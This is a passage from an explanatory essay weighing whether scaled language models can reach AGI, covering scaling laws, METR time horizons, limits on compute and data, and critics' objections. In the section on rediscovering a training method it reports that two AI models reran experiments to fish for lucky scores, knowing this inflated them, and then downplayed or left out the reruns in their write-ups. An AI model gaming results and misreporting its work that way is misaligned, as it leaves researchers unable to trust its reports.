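Both sides have money at stake. Leading AI companies raise capital on the expectation that larger models will be worth the cost, and their critics now raise capital on the opposite expectation. Transformer reports that World Labs, a world-model company founded by Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Another world-model company, Odyssey, raised $310 million. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

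A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight, but it is often hard to tell which statements do. Hassabis's 50% estimate is hard to classify. It seems to go against his interests because Google spends heavily on scaling, but DeepMind is known for original research and would benefit if AGI needed one or two big ideas.

AAAI has such ties too. Francesca Rossi, who led its study, works at IBM, which does not train models on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article about the survey, appears on IBM's website and stresses the need for structured reasoning as well as scale. None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results, but the survey is not independent of the industry's rivalries.

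Researchers' attachment to their own research programmes may bias them more than money does. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus each think AGI needs something close to what they have spent much of their careers on. They may have chosen their fields because they had good reasons to think so, in which case the overlap is no sign of bias. But their agreement that scaling alone is not enough is weaker evidence than it looks, because they disagree about what should be added, and at most one of them can be right that his own ingredient is the main thing missing.

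The same problem affects AAAI's result on symbolic methods. Of the people who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. The three researchers who chaired the reasoning chapter have worked for years on formal reasoning and planning. Few respondents said that reasoning required formal guarantees, and the chapter responded by suggesting that "an effort may be warranted to better communicate" the successes of formal methods. The chairs may well be right about those successes, but they were also defending their field.

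In a survey of AI researchers described by Tech Brew (2025), those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The result doesn't show which of these views came first.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered complaints that a poll of 2,778 researchers was biased in the other direction, towards alarm. Surveys also face a problem of access. The people who can see the leading companies' unreleased models and internal experiments usually have the most to gain from optimism. Two thirds of AAAI's respondents were academics, few of whom have that access, so the sample least exposed to commercial pressure may also be the least informed.

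Track records would help to settle whom to trust, but the few available are mixed:

- **Amodei** predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. A commenter on *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* pointed out that this had not happened even at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so he was too early rather than wrong about the direction.
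- **The LEAP experts** seem to have made the opposite mistake. In spring 2026 their median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

The software forecast suggests that many of the LEAP experts underestimated how fast progress would be. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts also fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. They also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median.

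Researchers are most reliable when they describe what current systems fail to do, because they can test it. They know much less about whether anyone will fix a given failure within a few years, and recent surprises have proved doubters wrong more often than right. The 76% figure from AAAI's survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the methods of early 2025 were incomplete, but much weaker evidence about whether LLMs can be the basis of AGI.

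It would be better to survey experts about each missing ability separately. The same commenter suggests this for Hassabis's list of what is still needed, and doubts that anyone can be confident of solving every problem on it soon when Hassabis himself seems unsure that the list is complete. Suppose AGI needs five further abilities and an expert gives each one an 80% chance of arriving by some date. If the five are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one breakthrough could deliver several of them, the chance is higher, up to 80% if they all arrive together. Two experts could agree about every item on the list and still give very different odds of AGI by that date, because they disagree about whether one breakthrough would solve several of the problems.

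## The argument that scaled language models will reach AGI

The case for scaling rests on four premises:

1. More compute lowers a model's prediction error by a predictable amount.
2. Lower prediction error brings broader ability.
3. Further training turns that ability into reliable work on long tasks.
4. Compute, data and power can keep growing for long enough.

In its question about scaling, AAAI didn't ask respondents which of these they doubted. This matters because someone who expects electricity to run out first can still think the method is sound, while someone who thinks that lower error does little for ability would expect no amount of electricity to help. The argument is also incomplete, because "long enough" means until the error is low enough and the tasks are long enough for AGI, and nobody knows where those thresholds are.

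### More compute lowers prediction error

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the team behind Chinchilla, fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can be sure which word will follow "I had lunch with". The other two terms are the reducible error, with A/Nᵃ due to the network's finite size and B/Dᵇ due to the finite amount of text. The team's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

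Here is what these constants give for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Error from finite size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Error from finite text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
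| Reducible error | 0.247 | 0.124 |
| Total error | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model needs 100 times as much. Its reducible error is half as large, about 0.12 instead of 0.25. The total error falls much less, so the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises only from about 14% to 16%.

These constants are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, a hundredfold increase in compute still cuts the reducible error in the example by at least half, from 0.16 to 0.07. The values also depend on the text and tokens that DeepMind used, so they can't predict the error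 of a 2026 model.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published newer evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the error. Chinchilla's error of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code that it had kept out of training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026)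 with a falling curve for Anthropic's models.

These charts plot error against the date, so they don't directly test a formula about size and data. OpenAI's acceleration could have come from more compute, better algorithms or a recovery from earlier mistakes. A LessWrong user argues for recovery in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, combined two years of research. If so, the slow decline before 2026 and the fast one afterwards are both poor guides to the long-run rate. The formula could still be correct, but it gives the error of a well-run training run, so a company that runs one badly can spend the money without getting the improvement.

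The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. With the 2022 constants, each halving of the reducible error takes roughly 100 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much. Shukla (2025) tries to translate these diminishing returns into a limit on ability in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. He fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and treated 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On that curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points to the score at 10²⁵ operations, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one point beyond 10²⁷.

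This is weak evidence of a wall, because scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, however fast the models are improving. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15. The formula is better evidence of diminishing returns. How much they matter depends on how useful a small reduction in error is.

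### Lower error brings broader ability

Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar, because text on the internet records the results of human thinking. Many tasks can also be written as text to continue. For example, a translation is a likely continuation of a sentence followed by a request to translate it.

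Pachocki describes pretraining as compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, software can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI merely use the intelligence pretraining creates.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that scale improves many abilities together. Researchers have tried to extract a few underlying abilities from LLMs' benchmark results, as psychologists do with human test scores. Kearns found that size predicts the results so strongly that the main "ability" these methods find is little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. This shows that larger models tend to do better across benchmarks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lower error, since larger models often differ in other ways too.

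A model's ability can improve a lot while its average error barely falls. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a new model gives that token a probability of nearly 100% where the old one gave it 1%. The error on that token falls by 4.6, which lowers the average by less than 0.0005. Diminishing returns in error therefore don't necessarily mean that ability is levelling off. However, a model could achieve the same reduction by memorising more football results, so a lower average doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

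Another difficulty is that ability does not seem to rise in a fixed proportion as error falls. OpenAI's figures show error falling faster in early 2026, but two indices that combine many tests, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI, did not break from their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that reasons at length can solve problems that it could not solve in a single step, and the error on single tokens doesn't measure this skill. If they are right, lower error does bring ability, but much of the ability of current models comes from later training.

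### Further training produces longer work

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The difference looks far larger when measured by the length of the tasks each model can do. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4o managed tasks that take a person about 5 minutes, and o3 managed ones that take about 2 hours.

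METR calls this measure the time horizon. The 2026 version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

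where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If k is 1, for example, it is a quarter of h.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI takes. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

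METR's 50% time horizons have grown very quickly. The table gives its January 2026 estimates, then a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
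| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. By then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

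In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures normally use the 50% standard, so the working week shouldn't be compared with Mythos's 3 hours at 80%. In January, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

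#### How far to trust the horizons

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

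The same multiple of task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, and much harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably easier than it looked. The easier range can't explain the rise from 1 hour to about 12 in the following year, because that rise happened entirely above 30 minutes.

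A more serious objection is that horizons are much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the chart implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from ECI scores, which may explain some of the gap. But 12 minutes is only about a fifteenth of the horizon METR measured for Mythos in May.

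Some of the shortfall may come from impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would fail to reach the 80% standard. The internal results look better at lower standards of reliability. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Results range from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex code for running models. So agents often complete work that would take a person hours, but a manager can't yet rely on them to do so.

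#### Success where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics, where results can be scored automatically, but the choice of a research direction is much harder to score because success may be ill-defined or take years to confirm. METR's main tasks are also scored automatically, so they test models on the kind of work that this training improves most. METR acknowledges the problem and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Models also fell short of professionals in METR's November tests of research judgment and in Hong's tests of office work at Epoch AI.

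The scaling view can still be right despite this objection if work that is hard to check is improving at the same rate from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels. Naam's estimate for OpenAI, comparing the same models, is that real work lags METR's tasks by a factor of 33. A lag of that size is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

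But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR-based forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. If it keeps widening, the delay isn't fixed, and progress on checkable tasks is little help in predicting when the rest will follow. Five months of data from one company can't settle this. Several years of horizons for tasks that people score by hand would help.

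METR's tests of research judgment provide some support for the scaling view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing a new evaluation. However, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

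### What the mathematical results add

This kind of training has gone furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day shared a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with a proof that a computer can check.

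OpenAI's models also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues cite this proof as something today's models can do only with a great deal of computing. gw infers from OpenAI's charts that the proof came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining.

These results are poor evidence for scaling alone if that means scaling the methods of 2020, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning have since transformed what LLMs can do in mathematics. If it means scaling the full set of 2026 methods, the October batch looks much more like scaling alone, because a single prompt leaves little room for a person to break the problem into steps or suggest an approach. The proof checker doesn't supply the ideas either, since it only accepts or rejects what the model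 writes.

Better pretraining probably helped too. If gw is right about the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, that model came after OpenAI's prediction error had begun to fall quickly. A company could separate the two effects by giving an older pretrained model the same reinforcement learning and counting how many of the problems it solves.

The results are stronger evidence of what LLMs can achieve than of how reliably they achieve it. The October model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received. That is extraordinary for open research problems, and a high failure rate does little harm when a checker can pick out the correct proofs. The same success rate would be useless for writing letters if somebody had to read 4,000 of them to find the 372 worth sending. So success in mathematics doesn't automatically transfer to other professions, even for a model with enough general ability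 to do the work.

### The inputs can keep growing

Training compute has grown fourfold a year because chips give roughly 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year and companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on them each year. Genewein and colleagues also count better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying all three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as sixfold a year.

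With the 2022 constants, increasing effective compute tenfold each year would cut the reducible error by about 30% a year. If companies stopped increasing their spending, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, and the error would fall by about 21% a year, at least at first. Algorithmic progress might then slow as well, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It could also speed up. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

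Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade without a major obstacle, but they also think the current approach might reach its limits by then. With the 2022 constants, a thousandfold increase would cut reducible error to a little over a third of today's level.

Electricity could become a limit soon afterwards. Suppose the largest training run uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If compute per run grows fourfold a year and chips do 1.5 times as much computation per unit of electricity each year, a run of the same length will need about 2.7 times as much power each year. It would need 19 gigawatts after three years and about 135 after five, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. Companies can spread a run over several sites or let it last longer, but neither would allow growth at this rate for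 another decade.

In a more detailed 2024 study of these limits, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 340,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, would probably be feasible by 2030. They found that power and chip production were the tightest constraints. The estimate supports the premise that the inputs can keep growing until 2030, but gives little reason to expect the same pace in the 2030s.

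The supply of human text may run short earlier. If developers increased parameters and text in equal proportion, as in the Chinchilla example, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated the usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, even after allowing for training on the same text several times. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and they expected developers to use up the supply between 2026 and 2032.

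A bigger network can't fully make up for limited training text. In the Chinchilla example, finite text accounts for 0.163 of the reducible error of 0.247, and adding parameters doesn't reduce that part.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage of human text fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate themselves, through reinforcement learning and by acting in simulations and the real world. This already works well for code and proofs, where LLMs are strongest and a program can discard the failures. In fields without a reliable check, where LLMs are weaker, a model's mistakes would go into the training data along with its successes, making this data a much less certain substitute.

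## The argument that language models lack something AGI needs

More compute and data won't produce AGI if AGI needs something that a language model can't learn from them. Critics name five such gaps: contact with the physical world, fast and lasting learning, an accurate internal model of how the world works, research judgment, and adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and developers might fill several without giving up on LLMs.

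### Contact with the physical world

LeCun told an audience in Paris in July that watching the world teaches a small child more than all the online text teaches the largest chatbot, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He supports the claim with a sum, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026):

- **A large language model** trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At 3 bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes.
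- **A four-year-old** has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He thinks text holds only a narrow and abstract part of human knowledge and gives a model no firm understanding of physics, causation or space.

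The two totals are about the same, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The argument also needs the premise that a child's 115 terabytes contain something useful that the text leaves out, and a count of bytes can't show that. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 18,000 long novels. A defender could reply that repetition is useful, since a child learns that objects persist by seeing the same ones again and again. That may be right, but then the argument depends on what the child sees rather than on the amount of data.

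People who have been blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive none of the visual data in the calculation and still reason as well as anyone else. But they can touch, hear and move, so their example doesn't show that a mind can do without any contact with the world.

LeCun's conclusion is also about models trained on text alone, so it may not hold for leading models, which now train on images and often video as well. A stronger version of his argument is that watching is no substitute for acting. Transformer points out that LLMs have trained on every book about driving and still can't drive a car. But three of the four definitions of AGI in the first section cover only mental abilities or non-physical work, so a system that can't drive could still qualify. Under those definitions, a lack of physical skill matters only if it also makes a model worse at desk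 work, as it might in architecture or mechanical engineering.

### Learning from little data

The Transformer writer qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. Many of those road miles were ordinary taxi service, so the ratio overstates what the system needed, but the gap is still very large. Language shows a similar gap. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. An LLM's 30 trillion training tokens contain more than 200,000 times as many words.

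This argument is hard to reconcile with LeCun's calculation. The calculation shows something only if everything a child sees counts as training data, but in that case a four-year-old has already used as much data as an LLM and isn't an especially efficient learner. A critic can hold both views by saying that sixteen years of seeing and moving prepared the new driver to learn quickly, so the human advantage is in reusing earlier experience.

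LLMs also reuse old experience. Even GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. They do worse when the examples don't make the skill explicit. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's house style and asked it for a graphic. It produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

Some researchers looking for a replacement for LLMs are also trying to make LLMs learn from less data. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero propose that a language model's internal states follow nearly straight paths as it processes a sentence. They add a term based on this idea to the training objective, aiming to need less data than scaling laws imply. If such additions work at scale, better training will make LLMs more data-efficient, and their current inefficiency will not be a reason to abandon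 them.

### Learning from experience

Sutton's objection is about where the learning signal comes from. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects its own predictions as events unfold. In its simplest form the rule is

V ← V + α(r + V′ − V)

V is the reward the system expects from its present position, r is the reward it receives on the next step, V′ is the reward it expects after that step, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 60% chance of winning, and after the next move its estimate rises to 70%. With α at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%. It uses the later estimate as the target, so nobody has to tell it the right answer.

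In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that LLMs lack this kind of feedback. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person would write next, but the model can't learn from a person's words whether its own action would have worked. An agent that learns from experience has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In Sutton's view, it also has to keep doing this for as long as it operates.

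Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards answers the first half of this argument. When a model writes a program that crashes, the crash is feedback that doesn't come from a person's words. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton themselves cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that combined a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. Transformer replies that most of what such models know still comes from human text, and that they struggle in open-ended situations without a clear reward.

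The second half of Sutton's objection stands, because a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. The main technical obstacle to updating them is catastrophic forgetting. The one-parameter model from the second section, whose errors on two tasks were θ² and (θ − 2)², shows the problem. When the model has mastered the first task, θ is 0. Training it only on the second task then moves θ to 2 and raises its error on the first from 0 to 4. Large networks have far more capacity to keep tasks separate, but they also forget.

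Researchers have tried several ways around this. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own study material from a passage and retrains on it. This raised the model's accuracy on questions answered without the passage in view from about 33% to 47%, but its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a network in which some parameters change quickly and others slowly, so that new learning needn't overwrite old learning. Both projects used small models.

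The other approach is to leave the network unchanged and give it better notes. This works well for facts, such as which database a company uses, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words, such as the designer's sense of when a chart is too full. Retraining an LLM is routine, however, and Sutton's argument doesn't show that developers can't make it continuous. Lasting learning would require a different kind of system only if networks of this type can't keep learning without forgetting.

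### Whether prediction builds a model of the world

Planning requires some internal model of what each action would lead to. LeCun doubts that predicting tokens can produce a good one, and two experiments with small transformers give conflicting evidence.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second, much simpler network, which could identify the colour of the disc on each occupied square from the first network's internal activity. To check that the first network used this information, they altered its activity to represent a different board, and its predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The network had therefore built an internal representation of the board because that helped it predict moves.

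In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist and routes that no car could drive. The model also coped poorly when it had to find detours. Closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

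The training data explain much of the difference. Li's model learned the board best from random games, which reach positions that no sensible player would. Vafa's team found that a driving model recovered a better map when trained on random routes than on efficient ones, and that an Othello model learned the board better from random games than from championship games. Training only on sensible behaviour puts little pressure on a model to learn what happens in unusual situations.

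Most human writing is more like championship play than random play, which is a reason for concern about pretraining. Later training could repair some of the damage, because agents that practise in software environments make many mistakes and see the results. Nobody has reconstructed a frontier model's whole picture of the world the way Vafa's team reconstructed a map, so it is hard to say how much of the damage later training could repair.

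The token format doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares two models of a simulated world called RayWorld. One predicts each new observation directly, and the other treats every observation as a token and predicts the next one as a GPT does. The researchers could read the state of the world almost equally well from both models' internal activity, with scores differing by at most 0.013.

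### New ideas and research judgment

Cao compares an LLM to a net with holes, which implies that some ideas will always escape it. According to 凤凰网, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind similarly argues that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius. He thinks an AI system should build physical intuition by running simulations in a virtual world before it derives formulas or writes code.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make it hard to maintain that LLMs can't produce anything new. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A critic could still call these results recombination, but most human discoveries also recombine older ideas, and the critic would need to say which result would count as new. There is better evidence of a gap in LLMs' ability to decide what is worth trying and whether it has worked.

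#### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can take a machine-learning project from idea to result. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper by human researchers on a training technique that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, were each given 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

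After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and it seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

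Newer models that had probably memorised the paper also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly copying the technique without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. So at least part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea rather than having one. This evidence covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

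#### Epoch AI's own work

The October and November tests at Epoch AI cover a wider range of work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October, models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

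In November Hong reported that Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The best score in October was 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the share of requirements that the best model failed to meet fell by about half in a few weeks, from 35% to 18%. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

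However, no model met the full employee standard on any task, and models failed at research in consistent ways. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault could be the most serious, because a system that can't recognise better work can't improve its own without outside help.

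#### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgment directly. Models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and are scored on how often they agree with experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test's 92 pairs are too few to be sure that this apparent decline is real. Random guessing would reach 60% about 3% of the time, and the original figure was the best of several models' scores. It is safer to conclude that no model has clearly beaten guessing and that newer ones haven't visibly improved, even as they solved famous problems in mathematics. The experts' labels are also opinions, and nobody yet knows which proposals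 would have led to good research.

These results matter most for the claim that LLMs will discover the design of AGI without being part of it. An LLM that can't tell a good proposal from a poor one could still help by running huge numbers of experiments, but people would have to choose most of them. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI similarly says humans "are still central to AI development", even though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

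### Adapting to unfamiliar tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separates skill from intelligence. With enough data and practice, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a known task, so high skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. On this view, an LLM holds a vast collection of learned patterns and applies whichever fits. It does well on tasks that resemble its training data but fails when a task needs a pattern it doesn't have, and scaling only adds more patterns.

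He designed the first ARC test around this distinction. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules are easy for most people and differ from puzzle to puzzle. In mid-2024, five years after the test appeared, leading LLMs used on their own solved fewer than a tenth of the puzzles.

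That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, and suggested that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the harness.

These scores refute the prediction that an LLM-based system couldn't adapt to new tasks of this kind, but not Chollet's definition, which is about efficiency. Astra may have needed far more preparation than a person, including practice on similar games, to become good at unfamiliar ones. Chollet has also said that AGI will have arrived only when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard it hasn't arrived, since Epoch's designer made a chart that Fable 5.1 couldn't. But each new puzzle of this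 type has stayed hard for AI for less time than the one before, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what LLMs can adapt to.

### How the proposed alternatives work

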